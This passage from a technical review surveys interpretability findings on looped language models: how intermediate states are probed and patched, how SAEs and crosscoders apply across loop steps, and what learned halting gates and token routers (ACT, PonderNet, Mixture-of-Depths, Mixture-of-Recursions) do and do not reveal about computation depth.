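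As with Zhang and colleagues' models, the pace depended on how many loop steps the model had. On eight-hop problems, a model with 16 loop steps made about one hop per step in two of the three runs examined, and had finished by step 12. A model with only four loop steps made several hops per step.

Sesodia and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these states. They copied in the states at the end of the prompt from a donor run with the same links but a different starting node. In two of three training runs, when they made the copy after the second loop step, the model always finished the donor's walk and gave the donor's answer. In the third, this happened only from the sixth step on. In a harder test, they copied the state from a prompt with different links. If the state holds only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the links in its own prompt. It did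 so in one of five runs, so in the others the current node is probably entangled with other information in the state.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found two different mechanisms for a similar task. Their models start from one entity and follow a list of relations, such as from a person to her employer to the employer's city. The models were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens. The MR-Loop design feeds the input back in and runs one loop step per token. The DR-Loop design, which follows the set-up of *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), reads the input once and trains with a random number of loop steps.

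MR-Loop keeps the current entity at one position and attends to the next relation at each loop step. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at that position with one from another example, the model applied the next relation from the original example to the other example's entity. This result mostly did not appear in the ring task. DR-Loop stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it, so the calculation moves along the text.

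Their most useful result for anyone who trains probes is that a model can fail to use an entity that is still readable from its state. In DR-Loop, the model can combine a newly computed entity with the next relation. A few loop steps later, the output matrix still identified one such entity 96.9 percent of the time, but the score for the next hop had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the old state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a new state cut the score to 0.031. The direction seems to mark whether an entity is ready for use.

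MR-Loop has a similar marker for relations. At the 14th relation of a longer input, replacing the relation's state with its state from after it had been used lowered accuracy to 9.4 percent. Adding the marker restored accuracy to 93.8 percent, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. A probe for only the entity or the relation would miss the difference between the two states.

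Correct answers didn't always come with correct intermediate states either. In one task, each step computes $s_k = (s_{k-1}x_k + 1) \bmod m$. With $m = 50$ and $x_k = 10$, $s_{k-1} = 7$ and $s_{k-1} = 12$ both give $s_k = 21$, so a model doesn't need to distinguish them. With $m = 11$, different values of $s_{k-1}$ always give different values of $s_k$ unless $x_k$ is zero. Liang and colleagues could read the intermediate values much more completely for $m = 11$ than for $m = 50$, although MR-Loop handled longer inputs in both cases. An intermediate value may therefore be missing only because the task didn't require it.

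### Why Huginn looks different

Unlike the small models, Huginn apparently doesn't take visible steps. Sesodia and colleagues attribute the difference to training, the task and the readout, and the other studies help us judge these explanations.

Huginn is trained with a random number of loop steps, and its training signal reaches back through only the last eight. This could make its steps less likely to specialize. But DR-Loop is also trained with a random number of steps and still moves through its task in order, so the random number can't be the whole explanation. The fed-back input can't be either, because MR-Loop has it too.

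The task probably matters more. A model can hardly follow links in a ring without going through the nodes, and training covers every number of hops. Ordinary text rarely requires such step-by-step work, and questions with three one-digit numbers require little of it. Huginn also gets most of those questions wrong, and we shouldn't expect to find the steps of a method that a model hasn't learned.

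The readout certainly accounts for the jumps between layers, and it may also have missed some content. In Sesodia and colleagues' own models, the logit lens tracked every hop in only one training run for each loop budget, while probes found the hops in most runs. Nobody appears to have trained probes for intermediate arithmetic results on Huginn.

A readout can also fail because an experiment has disturbed the loop. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed the normalisation that Ouro-2.6B applies between passes. The model's accuracy on a two-choice logic task fell from 64.2 percent to zero, below the 50 percent that guessing would give, because it no longer output valid answers. A newly trained probe did little better than chance, so in this case the answer was missing from the state as well.

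In small models trained from scratch, however, retraining the output matrix recovered a third of the accuracy lost in this way, and retraining the block's last layer as well recovered the rest. Much of the apparent loss of information after an intervention may therefore be a mismatch between the state and the layers that use it. Training a new probe after the intervention is a way to check this that takes little compute, though a linear probe can miss information that a retrained layer would recover.

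Fine-tuning Huginn on the ring task and applying the same probes would help separate the explanations. If the hops appeared one after another, the earlier negative result would be due mostly to the task used there. If Huginn learned the ring task and the hops still didn't appear in order, its original training or its design would be the more likely cause. Convergence time also has not been measured on Huginn or Ouro. Zhang and colleagues left that for later because tokenization and answer format would complicate the measurement.

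### One dictionary for every loop step?

Anyone training probes or SAEs on a looped model has to decide whether to share one across all loop steps or train one for each step. The weights are the same at every step, which favours sharing. Wang and Reid's finding in Huginn also favours sharing: lenses fitted separately at loop steps 8 and 12 were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991) when each activation was the same distance from its lens's target. Shifting one of them by a single loop step lowered the similarity to 0.43. In Ouro, the corresponding figures were 0.885 and 0.716, so sharing looks riskier there.

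The choice is easy to test for a probe, which can be trained at one loop step and then measured for accuracy at all the others, at the same place in the block. There is less evidence for SAEs, because nobody appears to have published one trained on a looped language model. The closest method is Wang and Reid's sparse decomposition, which rebuilds each state from up to 25 directions of the Jacobian lens. Each direction belongs to a vocabulary token, so the method can't find a concept that has no token of its own. On the boot riddle, it found "Italy" at more and more places in Ouro as the passes went on, while the tempting wrong answer "euro" declined after the second pass.

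Their first attempt with Huginn also shows that a shared readout can easily mislead. Concepts seemed to accumulate from one loop step to the next, but only because some steps were further than others from the nearest lens target. With a target at every step, the number of concepts was roughly flat through the middle of the loop.

The closest tested method for sharing features is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, write it as

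$$z = \mathcal{S}\Bigl(\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b\Bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell,$$

where $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{S}$ keeps only the strongest features. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, averaged over layers. Each feature has one strength for the token and a separate direction in each layer. In a looped model, the loop steps could take the place of the layers.

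In four ordinary models, the features of standard crosscoders were shared across far fewer layers than their decoder weights suggested. Demou and colleagues trained the crosscoders on eight layers, and a typical feature's decoder weights were spread over more than seven. But when they set the input from one layer at a time to zero, they found that a feature's strength depended on only about two. Many features responded to surface patterns such as digits. The researchers then hid randomly chosen layers during training and tied the weights of different layers together. This roughly doubled the number of layers that a feature depended on, and a language model judged 3 to 13 times as many features to have a coherent meaning.

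Another drawback of using the crosscoder on loops is that it gives each feature a single strength for the whole run, and the feature's direction at each step is the same for every prompt. It therefore can't show that Ouro reaches "Paris" on the first pass and "Italy" on the second. An ordinary SAE applied to one loop step at a time, with the same dictionary for every step, gives a separate code at each step and can show the difference. A crosscoder would be more useful if a concept kept its meaning while its direction changed from pass to pass.

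Settled states create a problem for either method. Suppose a model runs 16 loop steps and its state stops changing after the fourth. Pooling all the steps gives the dictionary 12 nearly identical copies of the settled state for every four states that were still changing. The reconstruction error would then mostly measure how well the dictionary reconstructs those copies. The features would also agree almost perfectly across loop steps, but Zhang and colleagues' argument implies that this would happen with any dictionary. It seems better to sample equally from before and after the state settles, and to count agreement between features only before it settles.

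## What decisions to stop or skip computation reveal

Once a looped model's state has settled, further passes add nothing. Some models therefore learn when to stop, and others learn which tokens can skip a layer. These decisions appeal to analysts because the model outputs them as plain numbers, one per token. The evidence that a high number means the token was hard is weaker than the published pictures suggest.

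### Halting probabilities that add up to a threshold

Learned stopping goes back to Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time, and Graves let it update its state several times per item. After each update $n$, a halting unit outputs a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first update where the running total reaches a threshold:

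$$N = \min\Bigl\{n : \sum_{k=1}^{n} h_k \ge 1-\epsilon\Bigr\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} h_k,$$

with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The network then passes on a weighted average of its states, in which the last state has the remainder $R$ as its weight. Suppose the halting unit outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops after three updates and weights the states 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

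Training adds a penalty of $\tau(N + R)$ per item, here 3.2$\tau$, because otherwise the network would tend to run as long as it could. Graves found the behaviour quite sensitive to $\tau$, which has to be chosen by hand. The number of steps the network takes therefore partly reflects the choice of $\tau$.

*PonderNet* (2021) uses the halting outputs differently. Each output $\lambda_t$ is the probability of stopping now if the model hasn't stopped already, so the probability of stopping exactly at step $t$ is

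$$p_t = \lambda_t\prod_{u<t}(1-\lambda_u).$$

With the same three outputs and a limit of four steps, the probabilities of stopping at each step are 0.30, 0.35, 0.14 and 0.21, where the last is whatever remains. The expected number of steps is 2.26. A model that stops when the running total reaches 0.9 would run all four steps, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would stop after two. An analyst could report any of these numbers as the token's depth.

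In trained models, the expected number of steps can differ greatly from the number actually run. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models with up to eight loop steps. In one with 370 million parameters, the halting probabilities implied an average of 3.74 steps per token, but the model ran an average of 7.76 under the usual 90 percent rule. Almost every token ran nearly to the limit, so the expected values are a poor guide to where this model would stop.

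### Routers with a fixed share

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, let tokens skip layers in an otherwise ordinary transformer. A router gives each token a score $r_i = w \cdot x_i$, and only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores go through the layer:

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\tilde X) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest} \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

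Here $f$ is the layer's attention and MLP, and $\tilde X$ contains only the selected tokens. In the best version, every other layer had a router that selected 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5 percent.

The table gives invented scores for two sentences at the first layer with a router, which admits two tokens.

| Sentence | The | old | zebra | Last word | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The old zebra ran" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | "old", "zebra" |
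| "The old zebra limped" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | "zebra", "limped" |

"Old" has the same activation and the same score in both sentences, because attention runs only from left to right. Yet the layer updates it in the first sentence and skips it in the second. If one entry of its activation is 1.0 and the layer's output there is 2.0, the entry becomes 1.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.2 in the first sentence and stays at 1.0 in the second. The route therefore depends on more than the word and everything before it.

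This rule can't be used during generation, because the later tokens don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict from a token's own activation whether the token would be among the top $k$, and its accuracy soon reached 99 percent. When this prediction decides the route, "old" takes the same route whatever tokens follow it. An analyst needs to know which of the two rules produced a recorded route.

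Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, applied routing to a looped block, so that each token gets its own number of loop steps. In one version, a router at each step selects which of the remaining tokens continue. With three steps, the shares are 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Nine tokens thus receive 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 updates, an average of two each, whether the text is a nursery rhyme or a proof. In the other version, a router scores every possible depth once at the start and commits the token to the highest:

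$$d_i = \arg\max_j\, g_i^{\,j}.$$

An extra loss pushes the model to use the depths equally often. Making a new choice at each step worked better, averaging 42.6 percent on six tests compared with 40.0 percent.

### Missing and copied activations

A token that skips a layer has the same activation before and after it. If a layer admits 12.5 percent of tokens, an SAE trained on all the layer's outputs would therefore receive seven unchanged activations for every one the layer computed. Filtering the training data by the router's decisions would fix this.

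In Mixture-of-Depths, a selected token can also attend only to other selected tokens, so "limped" can't attend to "old" in a layer that skips "old". Bae and colleagues tried a similar rule for looped blocks, and another in which every later step reuses the keys and values from the first step. Under the first rule, patching a token's state after it has left the loop can't affect tokens still in the loop, because those tokens can't attend to it. Finding no effect on them would therefore not be evidence about what the state contains.

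When a layer processes only a fixed share of tokens, a patch that raises one token's score can also cause another token to be skipped, much as a patch in H-Net's encoder can move a segment boundary. The same remedy should work in both cases, which is to run the patch once with the original routes held fixed and again with the routes free to change.

Some models keep computing after they appear to stop. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) points out that Ouro's released code runs every loop step for every token and uses the halting gate only to choose which state to decode. This saves no computation, but it gives researchers activations from every step. When a model processes several texts together, stopped tokens may also keep running until the slowest token finishes, as they do in Wu and colleagues' batched tests, so whether an activation exists can depend on the other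 texts in the batch.

### Routes shown and routes measured

Bae and colleagues conclude that the number of loop steps closely follows a token's semantic importance. They illustrate this with one short passage, in which "People", "Drugs" and "-ensively confident" get three steps, "and", a dash and a line break get two, and words of moderate importance usually get one. The example fits the conclusion poorly, since "and" gets more computation than most content words.

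*MoR-MLLM* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the multimodal successor, adapts a language model to answer questions about images, with five looped blocks of up to 32 steps each. In the paper's example question, "What is the dog doing?", the words get 7, 5, 4, 18 and 14 steps and the question mark gets 1. The image regions relevant to the question also get more steps than the background. Function words get fewer steps than content words, unlike in the earlier example, but this is again a single case.

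They also measured averages over whole test sets:

| Test set | Steps per image token | Steps per text token |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| MMBench | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| TextVQA | 11.5 | 10.4 |

The gap is smallest on TextVQA, where the answer depends on reading text in the image. On MMBench, image tokens fell from 15.0 steps in the first block to 9.9 in the last, while text tokens rose from 8.2 to 10.5. These results show that image and text tokens differ, but not that content words or relevant image regions get more steps. Showing that would require labels for each word and region.

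The closest measure of difficulty is the model's confidence in its answers to MMBench questions. The model averaged 13.6 steps per token on the quarter of questions where it was least confident and 10.9 on the quarter where it was most confident. A different mix of image and text tokens can't fully explain this difference, because 13.6 is above the average for both image tokens and text tokens.

However, this result is hard to reconcile with the published routing rule. If the router admits a fixed percentage of each input's tokens at every step, all inputs must have the same average depth. Since the averages differ, the model apparently used another rule during the measurement, perhaps one threshold for all inputs or a percentage taken over a whole batch. If the percentage was taken over a batch, a question's depth would depend partly on the questions processed with it.

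### How training a gate changes the states

A halting gate can also affect the computation it is supposed to measure. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separate the states a model passes through from the rule that picks one of them. Gates in the style of PonderNet train together with the model on

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t q_t(x)\,\ell_t(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(x)\,\|\,\pi),$$

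where $q_t$ is the gate's probability of stopping at step $t$, $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss there, and the last term pulls the gate towards a preset distribution $\pi$. The gate's probabilities thus also determine how much each step counts in training. If the gate rarely stops at step 2, training does little to improve the prediction at step 2, which gives the gate a good reason to keep avoiding it.

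To avoid this circularity, they trained other models with fixed weights $\pi_t$ in place of $q_t(x)$. After training, they added a rule that stops computation when the best answer's score leads the second-best by a set margin. The task was arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the models had at most six loop steps. The table shows the average number of steps needed to reach each accuracy, over three training runs.

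| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| Linear gate, equal $\pi$ | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| MLP gate, equal $\pi$ | Gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Fixed weights favouring early steps | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate, $\pi$ favouring early steps | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
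| MLP gate, $\pi$ favouring early steps | Gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

The gates did stop later on longer expressions, so they had learned something about difficulty. The weakness was in the states produced by joint training. When Popescu and colleagues froze the models and trained new gates, the new gates worked well on the states from fixed-weight training but brought no improvement on the states from joint training.

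The advantage of simple rules is much less clear in Ouro, whose developers added a second training stage for the gate alone. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer steps in seven, but it did both in only three, compared with two for the gate. Comparing the gate with the best of several simple rules each time also favours the simple rules. The trade-off between accuracy and steps is easier to see on OpenBookQA, where Ouro-1.4B scored 43.0 percent with all four steps, 42.0 percent with the gate at an average of 2.80 steps, and 39.4 percent with a simple rule at 2.01.

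Which method looks better can depend on how the researcher sets the threshold. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a trained probe on 8,517 questions. The gate saved more computation when thresholds had to keep the estimated accuracy loss within one percentage point, but the probe saved more when the upper confidence bound on that loss also had to stay within one point. The probe had no demonstrated advantage over measuring how much the answer probabilities had changed since the previous step. Much of the information about when to stop is evidently in the predictions, so a gate need not contain a separate estimate of difficulty.

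A late stop doesn't show that the model's most likely answer was still changing. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), the most likely token was already final after one step for 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens in Ouro and two other models. Most of the change in the probabilities came later, as the top token's lead grew.

### Other explanations for a high step count

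As with segment boundaries, extra computation doesn't always help with items that are hard to predict, and Graves found that step counts can reflect this. A network reading Wikipedia byte by byte took extra steps at spaces and even more at commas and full stops, although the character after a full stop is nearly always a space. It took no extra steps inside random ID numbers, where every digit is surprising. Step counts can therefore differ from surprisal, which boundary enrichment measures. But extra steps don't reliably indicate useful work. On a logic task, some of Graves's networks took more than ten steps on the easiest inputs.

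Word frequency is a more ordinary explanation. "Dog" is rarer than "the", and a router that scores activations with a single weighted sum could give high scores to a list of rare words. Researchers can check this by measuring how much a word's depth varies between contexts. If "dog" gets about 18 steps in every sentence, the router has probably learned something about the word and little about the difficulty of the sentence.

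Position can have a similar effect. "People" gets three steps in the Mixture-of-Recursions example, but it is also the first token of the passage. One router design that Bae and colleagues rejected left 66.7 percent of tokens "dead", meaning that the router never selected them for the last step in 500 sequences. That step takes one third of the tokens, so the router seems to have picked the same third every time. If they counted dead tokens by position, which seems the most likely reading, the router's choices did not depend on content.

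Training losses can make depths vary across tokens even if all tokens are equally hard. Zheng and colleagues add a loss that rewards varied depths, and without it the depths were much more concentrated. With this loss, some tokens have to get more steps than others, but the router can use any consistent rule to choose them. Retraining the model from a different random start would show whether the same tokens get the most steps.

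When a router selects a fixed share of tokens, a token can also get more steps just because its neighbours have lower scores. To test for this, a researcher could follow the same sentence with an easy text in one run and a difficult one in another. The sentence's activations would be identical in both runs when the first router scores them, so any difference in how that router treats the sentence would come from competition for places.

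### Forcing a token to stop or continue

Correlations can't settle what a step count means, but changing the count can. Let $L_i(d)$ be the prediction loss at token $i$ when it receives $d$ steps and all other tokens keep their usual number. The value of step $d$ is

$$V_i(d) = L_i(d-1) - L_i(d).$$

In an invented example, one token has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.15 after one, two and three steps. The second step reduces the loss by 0.8 and the third by only 0.05, so a good gate would stop after two. Another token, a digit in an ID number, has losses of 5.0, 4.98 and 4.97. It is much harder to predict, but a good gate would stop after one step because more steps barely reduce its loss. If gates respond to the benefit of computation, the last step they allow should reduce the loss much more than the next one would.

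In a cruder test, Wu and colleagues forced every token to stop after one step. They used models with 370 million parameters whose training scored the prediction after every step. The error was 1.430 bits per byte with a weak training penalty on late stops, and 1.157 with a penalty ten times as strong. How much a forced stop worsens predictions therefore depends partly on training, not only on the token. These figures are averages over all tokens, so they don't show whether a gate gives extra steps to the tokens that benefit most.

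To test the allocation as a whole, Wu and colleagues took the step counts that a 140-million-parameter model had chosen and randomly reassigned them among its tokens, keeping total computation the same. The error rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte, which is about two fifths of the model's lead over a model without a gate. Most of the lead therefore came from working well at a low number of steps, regardless of which tokens got them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for whole questions. Ouro's gate beat a random assignment of the same depths in only one case, by 88 to 86.1 percent, and with 50 test questions that difference could easily be chance.

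Forcing a model to stop computing on a token can do damage unrelated to the missing computation, so these experiments need controls. Later tokens normally attend to that token's keys and values at every step. Wu and colleagues found that when the keys and values were absent after a stop, their 370-million-parameter model was 0.035 bits per byte worse than the model without a gate. When it reused the last keys and values computed, it was 0.020 bits per byte better. A researcher who tried only the first option could wrongly conclude that the skipped steps were essential.

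The state at the stopping point may also be in a form that the output layers can't use. Some of Wu and colleagues' models learned to predict from a weighted average of all eight states. Decoding only the eighth state made them about 0.2 bits per byte worse, even though every step had run. Fitting a new output layer for each depth would help show whether a state is unfinished or just in a form that the original output layers can't use.

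Forcing a token to continue can also make its prediction worse. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows a single example in which extra loop steps moved a prediction away from the correct token. So a step with negative value isn't necessarily the result of a mistake in the experiment.

In a model where a layer processes a fixed share of the tokens, admitting one more token pushes another out. The researcher can let that happen or raise the limit by one. Raising the limit shows what the layer does for the added token, and comparing the two runs shows how skipping the layer affects the displaced token.
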